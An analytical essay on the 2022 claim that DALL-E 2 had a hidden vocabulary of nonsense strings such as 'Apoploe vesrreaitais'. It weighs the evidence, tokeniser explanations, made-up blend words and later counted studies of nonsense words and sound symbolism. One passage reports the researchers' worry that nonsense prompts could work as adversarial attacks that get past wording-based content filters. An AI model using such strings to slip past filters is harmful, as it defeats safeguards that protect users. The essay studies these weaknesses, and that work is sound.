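The researchers began with prompts that made the model put writing into a picture. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* lists three: a book with the word "vegetables" written on it, two people talking about vegetables with subtitles, and the word "vegetables" written in ten languages. The researchers read the letters in the picture by eye, typed them in as a new prompt, and checked whether the new pictures had a subject in common. When they didn't, the researchers picked out some of the words or tried the writing from another picture.

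The paper centres on four strings.

| String | Prompt for the original picture | What the string produced | How consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" | Vegetables, often as prepared dishes | In some contexts but not others |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | The same prompt, in the same picture | Birds, and sometimes other flying creatures | In most pictures |
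| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | The farmers prompt, run again | Insects and other pests | In about half the pictures; the rest showed mostly other animals |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles" | Seafood | Not stated |

The farmers prompt mentions vegetables but not birds. Daras suggested that the farmers were talking about birds "messing with their vegetables", and that the whales were likewise discussing their food.

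Daras and Dimakis then tried the bird string in longer prompts. "Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave a painting of a bird, and the string also worked in several other styles, although some of these pictures showed flying insects. Daras and Dimakis therefore suggest that it means "something that flies". They also joined two strings with an English verb in the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

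The researchers report that the insect string worked only about half the time and that finding robust strings took "a lot of experimentation". The bird string was by far the most reliable one they found.

### A secret language or a hidden vocabulary

Daras used the phrase "secret language" in his announcement, but the paper's title uses "hidden vocabulary", and he repeated that term when he replied to critics. It is a more modest term, because a vocabulary doesn't need a grammar. However, his web page about the work still refers to "the DALLE-2 language".

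Even "hidden vocabulary" combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A string has a stable image, so it gives the same kind of picture with many different seeds.
- Strings combine like words, so a string keeps its subject when the prompt also contains other words.
- The garbled writing in a picture expresses a meaning of the model's own, related to what the picture is about.

A nonsense string could easily produce the same kind of image consistently without combining with other words or having any connection to the picture it came from. Much of the dispute in the following days arose because people were arguing about different claims.

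### Whether a string has a stable image

The evidence is best for the bird string, partly because a critic confirmed it. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, ran the strings himself and argued in a thread that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. But HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* also quotes him as writing that it was "definitely weird" that the string gave birds "every time". He added that there was "for sure something to this". His confirmation carries more weight than another success from the researchers would, because he was looking for failures.

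Luck can't plausibly explain a result like that. If each picture had a 10% chance of showing a bird, whatever the nonsense prompt, ten birds in a row would happen about once in ten billion attempts, and nobody could search through that many strings by hand. So if the string really does give birds every time, it must affect what DALL-E 2 draws.

The effect's reliability is harder to judge because neither side published counts. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, a newsletter article, notes that birds and other flying creatures appeared in most of "an unspecified number of attempts". Even getting birds in all of ten attempts would leave a good deal of doubt about the true rate, because a string that produces birds 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of producing them ten times in a row ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$). *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) points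 out that the string may be less strongly associated with birds than the English word "bird" is. Daras and Dimakis could have tested this by running both prompts the same number of times.

The evidence for the other strings is weaker. When Hilton suggested that the researchers had been lucky with the whales, Daras offered another example. The prompt "Two men talking about soccer, with subtitles" had produced the word "tiboer", and when that word was used as a prompt, about four of the ten pictures showed sports. With only ten pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 12% to 74%. Nobody reported how often an arbitrary nonsense word produces pictures of sports, so we can't tell whether 40% is unusual.

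The insect string has a similar problem. About half its pictures showed insects and most of the others showed different animals, so it may be tied to animals in general. Insects are a large group and would turn up fairly often in a random selection of animals. To test whether the string was tied to insects specifically, the researchers would have needed to run other strings that tended to produce animals and compare the proportion of insects.

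The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string worked. He wrote in a thread that the finding was "not a hoax", but that the strings were just random, and that random strings can point to consistent regions of the embedding space. The seed doesn't affect a prompt's text embedding, so we should expect at least some strings to produce similar images across seeds. Bach also wrote that the system moves the image towards a local maximum of its measured similarity to the text. DALL-E 2's decoder doesn't work that way, but his main point doesn't depend on this claim.

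Hilton's best guess was "random chance", which doesn't necessarily contradict Daras and Dimakis because it can mean two things. It may be an accident that a particular string gives birds rather than, say, boats, even though it gives birds reliably. Or the subject may change at random from one picture to the next. Hilton's own report of birds "every time" rules out the second explanation for the bird string, but random variation between pictures remains a reasonable explanation for "tiboer" and perhaps for the whales.

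Several people suspected that this particular string produces birds because of the pieces the tokeniser splits it into.

### Whether the strings combine like words

Hilton argued that words in a secret language would have to keep producing the same subject when the rest of the prompt changed, as ordinary nouns do. "A beetle", "a beetle, 3D render" and "a cartoon of a beetle" should all give beetles. In most of his experiments, he added a few words about style to the prompt.

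The insect string did not produce insects when Hilton added other words to the prompt. He got things related to the sea when he added "3D render" and pictures of grandmothers when he asked for cartoons. Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, quotes his conclusion that the results looked "a lot more like stochastic, random noise" than a language.

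Daras replied that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. He suggested that the strings might leave the generator with low confidence, so small changes to the prompt would move it in random directions. "Vicootes", for example, meant vegetables in some contexts but not in others.

This is plausible, because an added word can change the embedding of the whole caption. Training on many captions that combined common nouns with words for styles adjusted the text encoder's weights to keep both the subject and the style. The encoder would have had no such training with "Contarra". But if Daras is right, he has explained why the string doesn't behave like a word. His reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any prompt that fails can be called hard afterwards unless someone can say in advance which prompts are hard.

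Hilton's tests had a gap too, because he didn't report comparing the strings with real but rare words, only with common ones like "beetle". If the Latin name of an obscure beetle also stopped producing beetles when someone added "3D render", the failure would reflect how DALL-E 2 handles unfamiliar words in general, and we would learn little from it about nonsense strings.

The prompt for birds eating bugs is weak evidence that nonsense strings combine, because the insect string may have had no effect. The prompt joined two nonsense strings with the English word "eating", and some of the pictures showed both subjects in the right relationship. But birds very often eat insects in photographs. If the first string gives a bird, "eating" may be enough to put an insect in its beak, whatever comes after it.

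Two further prompts would have helped test whether both strings affected the pictures. One would replace the insect string with a different nonsense string. If the birds still ate bugs, the insect string wasn't needed. The other would swap the two strings. Photographs rarely show an insect eating a bird, so pictures of that would be much stronger evidence that both strings contributed and that their order mattered. However, DALL-E 2 might have failed the second test even with English words, so that test would also need the prompt "a beetle eating a bird" as a comparison.

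In a June 2022 article for The Conversation, the AI researcher Aaron Snoswell also observed that individual strings don't necessarily combine into coherent pictures, as they would if DALL-E 2 had a real language. He concluded that it "probably does not have" one. He thought it might be more accurate to say that it had its own vocabulary, though even that was uncertain.

The bird string still produced birds in several styles, so it behaved more like a word than the other strings did. But the only evidence that strings combine in general is one robust string and one prompt that would probably have worked anyway.

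Daras's other defence was that the strings are an adversarial attack, which doesn't have to work every time. He wrote that if a system behaves unpredictably even one time in ten, that is still a serious problem for security and for understanding the model. Both researchers worried in particular that people could use nonsense prompts to get past filters that block requests by their wording. These concerns are a good reason to study the strings, but they don't support the claim that the strings form a vocabulary, because a word would have to work more reliably than one time in ten.

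### Whether the garbled writing has a meaning

The report's most striking suggestion, and the one with the least evidence, was that the writing in the pictures had meaning. If the farmers' subtitles really referred to vegetables and birds, the model would have had its own words for things and used them appropriately when it drew a conversation.

Bach thought the connection was spurious. In his view, DALL-E 2 assembled letters and parts of letters but couldn't fit them into consistent spellings. The results somewhat resembled the text the prompt asked for, but he wrote that "You get different 'secret words' every time." This objection is important because words in a vocabulary ought to recur. If "Vicootes" were the model's word for vegetables, it should appear in many pictures of people talking about vegetables. Bach didn't say how many pictures he had looked at, but anyone with access to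 DALL-E 2 could have checked his claim by running the farmers prompt a few hundred times.

His remark about similarity also suggests a simpler explanation for "Vicootes". It begins with v and ends with "es", like "vegetables", so it may be a bad attempt at spelling the word in the prompt, much as "Deinp Lerpt" resembles "Deep Learning". Typing in a misspelling could easily produce some vegetables. The writing would then be related to the subject of the picture only because it was a garbled English word. This is a guess from the spelling alone, and it can't explain the bird string, which looks nothing like "vegetables".

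The researchers relied on a looser connection for birds. They had no specific prediction about what the farmers' second phrase would mean, and decided only after seeing images of birds that farmers might sensibly discuss them, though they could have said the same of insects, cows or rain.

A made-up calculation shows how much this flexibility matters. Suppose that any nonsense string has a 5% chance of producing mostly vegetables, and the same chance for birds, for insects and for livestock. If the researchers try ten strings and accept only vegetables, they have a 40% chance of at least one match. If they accept any of the four subjects, the chance rises to 89%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the researchers did try various texts and select the ones that worked. We would expect such a search to produce a few good matches even if the writing meant nothing.

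According to Millière, most of the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures doesn't seem reliably associated with any visual concept when someone uses it as a prompt. He thinks the phrase "hidden vocabulary" may be misleading, and objects that the method gives no reliable way of finding a string for a chosen subject. He doesn't give a count, so we can't calculate a success rate from his observations, but they agree with the researchers' statement in the 2022 report that robust strings were hard to find.

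Nonsense strings that don't come from a picture can also produce consistent images. Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, made up the prompt "placoactin knunfidg" from the names of two groups of fish on Wikipedia. Analytics India Magazine reports that DALL-E 2 consistently drew fish in response. Because he made up the string himself, these consistent results can't be evidence that the model uses it to write about fish. Likewise, getting birds from the bird string doesn't show that it meant birds in the farmers' subtitles.

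Copying the strings from the pictures introduced another source of error, because the letters were often distorted, and the published versions differ. The paper's abstract has "vesrreaitais", but Daras's web page also has "vesrreaitars". The whales' text is "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" in one account and "Wa ch zod rea" in another. Sankaran reports that the researchers read the longer version in the picture and got pictures of seafood from the shorter one. If so, they left out a word between reading the string and testing it. Small differences can matter, since Snoswell reports that removing single characters from the strings seemed to corrupt the pictures "in very specific ways". Someone guessing at a smudged letter may also choose one that makes the string look more like a word, and some of the string's effect would then come from the reader's guess.

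Rachael Tatman, who teaches people about language technology, found the paper helpful because it showed how easily people see things in a "language-y" way. Subtitles under two farmers look like speech, so people naturally ask what they mean. The same letters on a blank background might have interested no one.

The paper contains no fair test of the writing, although one was possible without access to the model's internals. Researchers could have generated pictures with writing for 20 different subjects and asked people who didn't know the subjects to copy out the text. They could then have used every copied string as a prompt, including the unpromising ones, and asked other people to match the new pictures to the 20 subjects. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so a much higher score would show that the writing carried information about the subject. They could have checked whether this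 was more than bad spelling by repeating the test without the strings that resembled a word in the prompt that produced them.

### What the researchers could not look at

Snoswell pointed out that only a small number of people could use DALL-E 2 at the time, and that those who shared pictures on Twitter had usually chosen them from a larger set. He advised readers to treat such pictures with caution. This applies to the critics' pictures as much as to the researchers', because someone trying to show that a string fails can also choose the oddest results.

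Users also couldn't examine the steps between the prompt and the picture, so Daras and Dimakis couldn't directly test their conjecture about the text encoder. If "Vicootes" is an adversarial example for the encoder, its embedding should be unusually close to that of "vegetables". A researcher with access to the encoder could check this in a few minutes by computing the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and comparing it with the similarity between "vegetables" and several thousand other nonsense strings. Daras and Dimakis could only infer the embedding from finished pictures, after the prior and the decoder had added variation.

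None of this excuses the missing counts, as the researchers needed only the finished pictures to record how many showed birds.

### Whether anyone can repeat the test

The public can no longer repeat the original test. OpenAI planned to close the website where people had used DALL-E 2 on 1 May 2025. In *Labs.openai website down despite may 1st deadline*, a thread on the company's forum, a user explained that programmers could still reach the model at the time through the API, the interface that lets other software send it prompts, but wouldn't vouch for its quality having stayed "untouched". If OpenAI had changed the model by then, a failure to get birds in 2025 might not have been evidence against the 2022 result.

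DALL-E 2 is no longer available through the API either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records its removal on 12 May 2026, six months after the company had warned developers. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) describes the planned removal of the last DALL-E tool in ChatGPT that summer. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so the experiment might still be repeatable, though in practice only with the company's help.

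The missing counts therefore probably can't be recovered. The published pictures can't replace them, because nobody recorded how many others the researchers and their critics had seen and left out. Researchers can still try nonsense words on other image generators and count the results, as *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) did when it compared 200 made-up words of one kind with 100 of another. But another generator may have a different tokeniser, text encoder and training set, so even if "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced castles there, it could still have produced birds in DALL-E 2.

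## How pieces of real words can give a nonsense word its image

The leading explanation of the bird string starts with how CLIP's published tokeniser divides it into tokens. Millière noticed that the string shares its first tokens with the scientific names of two bird families, the swifts (Apodidae) and the weavers (Ploceidae).

| Word | How the tokeniser splits it | What it names |
|---|---|---|
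| apoploe | apo, plo, e | Nothing |
| Apodidae | apo, then the rest of the word | Swifts |
| Ploceidae | plo, then the rest of the word | Weavers |

*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* gives this split of "apoploe" as a possibility, and it fits Millière's observation. The token "plo" is the same in the middle of "apoploe" as at the start of "Ploceidae", because the tokeniser marks the token that ends a word but not the one that begins it.

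Daras and Dimakis had searched for ordinary foreign words that their strings might misspell, and found none. Millière's match is looser because only the openings of the words match, and he found it already knowing that the string produced birds. If it had produced fish, the fish families Apogonidae and Plotosidae would have offered a similar explanation, at least if the tokeniser splits those names in the same places. How often training captions containing "apo" and "plo" accompanied pictures of birds matters more, but OpenAI hasn't published those captions.

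Millière suggests only that the shared tokens may be part of the reason. Those tokens don't explain what "vesrreaitais" contributes, and he doesn't report trying the two words separately.

### How an encoder could combine the pieces

CLIP's text encoder starts with a list of numbers for each token and combines these lists into the caption's embedding. If a picture of a swift has a caption containing "Apodidae", training adjusts the encoder so that this sequence of tokens moves the embedding towards birds. Some of that effect may remain when "apo" appears in a word that was never in the training captions.

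Familiar words that start with the same letters as a nonsense word may interfere with its image less than we might expect. Byte-pair encoding gives very common words their own tokens, so a word like "apollo" may never produce the token "apo". Tokens like this occur mainly in rarer words, including scientific names.

A toy encoder that simply adds up its tokens' lists shows how two weak associations can reinforce each other. Let "apo" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "plo" be (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the first number is the association with birds and the others are unrelated associations. Each token has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the pure bird direction, (1, 0, 0). Their sum is (1.2, 0.8, 0.8), and its similarity is

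$$\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.73$$

The sum is closer to "bird" than either token is, because the bird part is the only part the tokens share. A real encoder does much more than add, but shared associations can affect its output in the same way.

The generator must also be able to draw something recognisable from a combined embedding. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion, which also uses a CLIP text encoder. They took 1,000 random pairs of common nouns, mixed each pair's embeddings in varying proportions and generated ten pictures from each mixture. They then used CLIP to check which of the two things each picture showed.

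When both nouns had equal weight, 62% of the pairs gave at least two pictures out of ten that each showed both things. "Armour" and "spider" gave armoured spiders, and "calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave. When one noun had only a tenth of the weight, that share fell to between 14% and 26%.

This makes it plausible that two pieces associated with birds would together give a bird. But Matsuhira and colleagues chose the mixtures themselves, so they didn't show that CLIP places a nonsense word between the words whose pieces it contains. They also tested nonsense words such as "broin", which gave blends of brains and bones. For those tests they used a different encoder, trained to place a word near others that sound like it, so we can't learn much from the results about how CLIP handles spelling.

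### Words built from several languages

Millière also tested the idea by choosing a subject first and then building a word for it from pieces of its names in German, Italian, French and Spanish. For birds, he combined pieces of "uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vögel" and "pájaros" into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. In the toy encoder, four tokens that shared only a bird part of 0.6 would reach a similarity of 0.83.

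He tried some of the words on DALL-E mini as well. A dash means that the paper shows no pictures from that model.

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| uccoisegeljaros | Birds | Birds | – |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Birds | Houses |
| insekafetti | Bugs | Bugs | Bugs |
| avflugzereo | Planes | Planes | Planes |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | Cliffs | Cliffs | Cliffs |
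| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Lizards | Houses |

These results are better evidence for shared pieces than the match with bird families, because Millière had a subject in mind before he generated the pictures. He also says he didn't hand-pick the DALL-E 2 samples for most of these words, but he doesn't say whether he discarded any words that failed, and he gives no counts. Scrambling the letters of each word would have been a useful comparison. If "uccoisegeljaros" produced birds and its scrambled versions didn't, the order of the letters, and so the pieces they form, would have to matter.

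It's less clear which pieces produce the image. Millière cut some words without regard to token boundaries, and "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" worked just as well on DALL-E 2. The tokeniser splits the finished word afresh, so the parts a person joins aren't necessarily the tokens the encoder receives. These words may still work because enough of the original tokens survive, or because different tokens have similar associations.

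Millière also reports "some success" using the blends in longer prompts. One was "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", where the made-up words stand for a butterfly and a firefighter. This is a better test of whether such words combine than Daras and Dimakis's prompt about birds eating bugs. Butterflies rarely land on firefighters in photographs, so if a firefighter appears, it probably comes from the made-up word.

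### Words that only look like a category

Millière made some of his words without deliberately using parts of real ones. He gave both models mock-Latin species names such as "ceralineus rabaventis" and "rygamera pultris", and both drew living things. He reports that names resembling those of medicines, such as "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen", easily evoke medicines in DALL-E 2. Among his invented place names, "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian village and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town.

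He explains these results by the general form of the words, but CLIP's text encoder receives only token numbers, not the shapes of letters. Any resemblance to Latin must therefore come from the tokens, perhaps from endings that many species names share. If so, the blends and the mock-Latin names work in similar ways. A piece of "mariposa" is associated with one subject, and an ending such as "-ensis" with a whole category.

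People also make associations like these. *Signal in Noise* (2022), which examines made-up words in a language model that works with letters, notes that different people can interpret the same made-up word in similar ways.

The form of the bird string may also affect what DALL-E 2 draws. Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes Hilton's suggestion that it "looks like a binomial name for some birds or bugs", meaning a two-part species name. A Latin look could explain why DALL-E 2 drew animals, but not why it drew birds rather than beetles. When Millière turned English words into mock-Latin, "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. Perhaps the string's form suggests a living thing and "apo" and "plo" make it a bird, which would fit with the flying insects that Daras and Dimakis sometimes got.

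### The same words in DALL-E mini

Despite its name, DALL-E mini differs from DALL-E 2 in its training data and tokeniser, and it doesn't use diffusion. Blends that worked on both models therefore can't depend on a peculiarity of DALL-E 2.

The most informative failure is one of the butterfly words. "Farpapmaripterling" produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling" produced butterflies, although both contain "marip", "far" and "terling". The two words look much alike to a person, so a general resemblance to the names of butterflies can't easily explain the difference. The order of the parts and the tokens they form probably matter, but the paper doesn't show how DALL-E mini's tokeniser splits either word.

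Millière suggests that the houses may be a different kind of success, in which French-looking words produce French-looking architecture. The place name "Beaussoncour" provides some support, since it produced a historic French town in DALL-E 2 and something like seventeenth-century French portraits in DALL-E mini. Both results were associated with France, even though their subjects differed. This explanation is reasonable for "voiscellpajaraux", which ends like a French plural, but less so for the lizard word, which doesn't look very French. Millière could have tested it by asking people which language each word resembled before he generated the pictures.

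He also notes that some blends worked only on DALL-E 2, while none seemed to work only on the other model. This could mean that larger models with more training data learn stronger associations between pieces of words and pictures. But if he kept words because they worked on DALL-E 2, we would expect the same pattern even if both models had learned these associations equally well.

### A fault in the encoder, or a chance landing place

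If Daras and Dimakis are right that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, the embedding of the bird string lies close to that of "bird". Pieces shared with real words could be why it lies there, so both explanations may be right. They conflict only if the embedding is close to "bird" because of an accidental fault in one encoder, unrelated to any pattern in the captions. Researchers had a similar disagreement about altered photographs, and found that some work because of real patterns in the data and others only because of faults in a single network.

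Shared pieces could matter even if the conjecture is wrong, because "apo" and "plo" could affect the picture through DALL-E 2's prior without bringing the embedding close to that of "bird".

Bach's view is that random strings can point to consistent regions of the embedding space. This explains why one string's pictures resemble one another, without assuming that the string contains pieces of bird names or that the model has a fault. But on this view, it is only by chance that the pictures show birds.

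AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* gives some informal support for this. Its author, Janelle Shane, gave DALL-E 2 the string "wltlttf", from an old program for naming paint colours, and got a clear, identifiable set of images. The string had never appeared in a DALL-E 2 picture, so she concluded that clear images alone aren't enough to tell the model's garbled writing from random text.

Some subjects recurred in her trials. "Cnlomeno", copied from a picture of "common mammals", produced images of pieces of food and grand architecture. Words from pictures of a robot talking about language produced images of foods and invertebrates. Nonsense words may therefore produce some subjects much more often than others.

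*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that most random strings gave inconsistent pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of the made-up words that did give consistent pictures contained real words, such as the Swedish "skog" (forest) in "skogum".

### Changing the letters, the tokeniser or the encoder

The explanations predict different results when someone changes one part of the process.

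| Change | Shared pieces | Accidental fault in one encoder | Chance landing place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a letter | Birds become less common mainly when the change breaks up "apo" or "plo" | Birds may disappear wherever the letter was | The subject may change, wherever the letter was |
| Retrain with another tokeniser | Birds remain if the new tokens still connect the string to bird names | Birds disappear | The subject probably changes |
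| Replace the encoder but keep the tokeniser | Birds remain if the new encoder learned from similar captions | Birds disappear | The subject probably changes |

The last two columns are almost the same, but comparing embeddings would distinguish them better. If the position of the string's embedding is due to chance, "bird" may be only the nearest of many distant subjects.

If tokens matter, we would expect removing a single character from a nonsense word to change the pictures in specific ways, because it can change the word's tokens. The small tokeniser that learned "ug", "un" and "hug" splits "unhug" into "un" and "hug". Without the n, the word still contains the token "hug", but without the g it becomes "un", "h" and "u". In The Conversation, Snoswell reported that removing single characters does specific damage, and took this as a sign that neither tokens nor "garbage in, garbage out"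 fully explains the strings. But he doesn't say which letters people removed or how the pictures changed, so we can't use his observation to choose between the explanations.

Daras and Dimakis also asked whether Imagen, a Google image generator that processes captions with a language model instead of CLIP, has a similar vocabulary of nonsense words, and the question remains open. If these words get their images from pieces they share with real words, Imagen might have one too, because a language model can also learn that "Apodidae" appears near words about birds. Failure to find one would be harder to interpret, because DALL-E 2 and Imagen differ in much more than their encoders.

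Millière's trials on DALL-E mini come closest to a test with another tokeniser, but that model also differs from DALL-E 2 in design and training data. The trials didn't include the bird string.

A cleaner test would keep the encoder and the letters the same and change only how the letters are split into tokens. The encoder receives token numbers, so a researcher with direct access could enter "ap", "op", "lo" and "e" in place of "apo", "plo" and "e". If shared pieces produce the birds, the embedding should move away from "bird". OpenAI never released the encoder inside DALL-E 2, so outside researchers would have to use a public version of CLIP. They would first need to check that the original string lies close to "bird" there too.

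## Counted experiments with many nonsense words

Most of the evidence so far concerns individual nonsense words that someone noticed or chose to report. Later researchers made nonsense words by a fixed rule, tested the whole batch and counted the results. This method includes the failures and prevents anyone from picking a word because its pictures happened to look good.

### Sharp and round letters

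Most people shown a spiky shape and a rounded one, and asked which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", call the spiky one "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether image models make similar associations with made-up words.

The letters were sorted into two sets by the sounds they usually stand for in English. The "sharp" set had the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e and i, and the "round" set had b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u. Both sets also included the vowel a. Every word had three syllables, the last the same as the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels give 18 syllables, so each set produced 18 × 18 = 324 words, for a total of 648.

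To score a word, the researchers first needed a direction in CLIP's embedding space that runs from round to sharp. They took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "plump" and "circular", put each into a short prompt and computed its embedding, scaled to length 1. They added up the sharp embeddings and subtracted the round ones. If $d$ is the result and $\hat{v}$ is a made-up word's embedding, also of length 1, the word's sharpness score is

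$$\gamma = \hat{v} \cdot \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

This is a projection, which measures how far the embedding extends along one direction and ignores the rest. Suppose there is one adjective of each kind, with "spiky" at (0.8, 0.6) and "plump" at (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the part they share, so $d$ is (0, 1.2), which has the direction (0, 1). A made-up word at (0.96, 0.28) then scores 0.28, towards the sharp end.

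For CLIP, the researchers scored the embedding of each word's prompt. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 pictures for each word and scored the average of the pictures' CLIP embeddings. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round one. Random scores would give 0.50. CLIP reached 0.77 and Stable Diffusion 0.74, so the letters clearly affect the result, but the round word still scores higher in about one pair in four.

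The reverse test gave stronger results. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used the made-up words to define the direction, then scored the 20 adjectives along it. The AUC was 0.98 for CLIP and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion. Averaging over 648 words removes most of the individual words' peculiarities.

The researchers tried nine prompts with CLIP, and the AUC for the full set of made-up words stayed between 0.75 and 0.84. The result for "kiki" and "bouba" alone depended heavily on the prompt. When all the words were ranked by sharpness, "kiki" was 67 percentile points higher than "bouba" with one prompt and 35 points lower with another. A test of only this famous pair could have supported either conclusion.

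### How visible the difference is

Stable Diffusion processes captions with the same kind of CLIP model that the researchers used to score its pictures. A shared quirk could therefore make the pictures seem to match the words better than they do. To check this, the researchers counted the corners in each image with a program that doesn't use CLIP. Pictures from sharp words averaged 12.75 corners and pictures from round words 11.47. The difference is statistically significant, but the published test result implies a gap of only about 0.13 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

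People also found the difference hard to see. In a user study, 75 participants saw one picture from a sharp word and one from a round word, and matched the words to the pictures. They were right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Another 100 people did the same with pictures for "kiki" and "bouba" and were right 73% of the time. About half of the participants across both groups had heard of the kiki–bouba effect, but leaving them out hardly changed the results (56% and 70%).

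Alper and Averbuch-Elor also fitted a statistical model that gave "overall" success rates of 78% and 89%, which are hard to reconcile with the raw shares. The model had a separate term for each question, so these rates may describe a single reference question rather than the average question.

A search of two billion training captions found only 12 that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba", so it is unlikely that Stable Diffusion had simply learned about the experiment. The associations more probably come from real words. Two of the four text-only language models tested showed the effect about as strongly as CLIP, so it can arise without any training on pictures. Some made-up words also produced objects with similarly spelled names, such as doughnuts for "donudo".

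### The same words with plain shapes

Other researchers have had much less success with tests closer to the original psychology experiments. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) used pairs of abstract shapes, one curved and one jagged. A program drew many of the pairs by joining random points, with curves for one shape and straight lines for the other. For each shape, they recorded the word CLIP gave the highest probability. They counted a pair as correct only if the curved shape got a round word and the jagged shape got a sharp one.

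With ordinary adjectives, the two versions of CLIP got about 80% of the pairs right. With made-up words, including ones built with Alper and Averbuch-Elor's rule, the models mostly scored around chance. CLIP usually gave the highest probability to the same few words, whatever the shape.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. The 2023 CLIP test compared text with text, whereas this one compared text with images. Recording only the top word is also a stricter test, because it hides a weak tendency across hundreds of words if the same few always rank first. The made-up words may also be associated with objects rather than outlines. According to Alper and Averbuch-Elor, "butterball", "yolk" and "doughboy" were among the real nouns that Stable Diffusion placed closest to the round made-up words. "Bodubo" could therefore produce a plump character without being linked to a plain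 curved line.

Results from Japanese support an explanation based on vocabulary. *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models* (Iida and Funakura, 2024) repeated the 2023 method with Japanese models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the study did not find the expected effect, although Japanese speakers show it more strongly than speakers of 25 other languages. The letter p is "sharp" in the 2023 scheme, but several Japanese words for round things begin with it, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby). A model trained on Japanese text might therefore learn to associate p with roundness.

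Two further studies tested whether models choose the names that people would. *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) tested four models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, and found no consistent effect. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (Loakman, Li and Lin, 2024) had GPT-4, Gemini and LLaVA choose between two made-up names for pictures of spiky or rounded things. In most cases, the models' choices agreed with those of ten people no more often than chance. Agreement was higher for size than for shape, and for some pairs of names GPT-4 matched people more than 90% of the time. Neither study tested what a nonsense word makes an image generator draw.

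### Words built from English sound clusters

In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Andrew Fraser measured how consistent each nonsense word's pictures were, regardless of what they showed. He started from groups of English words that share a sound and a kind of meaning, such as "crash", "crush" and "crumble". He combined ten openings like "cr-" and "sn-" with ten middles and eight endings like "-oid" and "-us", and used 200 of the resulting words. For comparison, he used 100 random pronounceable strings such as "diwoz", 50 strings of consonants such as "nkblq", and four known words.

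Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each of the 354 strings, using the same 16 seeds every time. Fraser computed a CLIP embedding for each of the 5,664 pictures and found its nearest neighbour among all the others. A string's score, called Purity@1, is the share of its 16 pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same string.

| Strings | Number | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Perfect scores |
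|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.3125 | 7 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.6875 | 1 |

The difference between the first two groups is about half a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.00001$). If the strings had no effect, the average score would be about 0.003, because only 15 of a picture's 5,663 possible neighbours come from its own string. The consonant strings averaged roughly 50 times that, although at least half of them scored zero. So some random strings give consistent pictures, as Joscha Bach had argued about DALL-E 2.

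A string can get a perfect score without producing consistent pictures, because eight pairs of lookalike pictures would score 1.0 even if the pairs had nothing in common with one another. The score also depends on the other strings in the experiment. If two strings both produce goblins, the nearest neighbours of one string's pictures may be the other string's pictures, and both strings will score low even though each is consistent.

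### Whether the sounds explain the scores

Fraser gives most weight to three of the words with perfect scores, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix". They produced robots, dune buggies and a character in the style of Franco-Belgian comics. He describes the results as new visual ideas that the model constructed from sound patterns alone.

His own rules for excluding words don't support this. He rejected "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom", but "crashax" contains "crash" and "broomix" contains "broom". Applying the rule consistently leaves only "snudgeoid", which may have produced robots largely because it ends like "android" and "humanoid".

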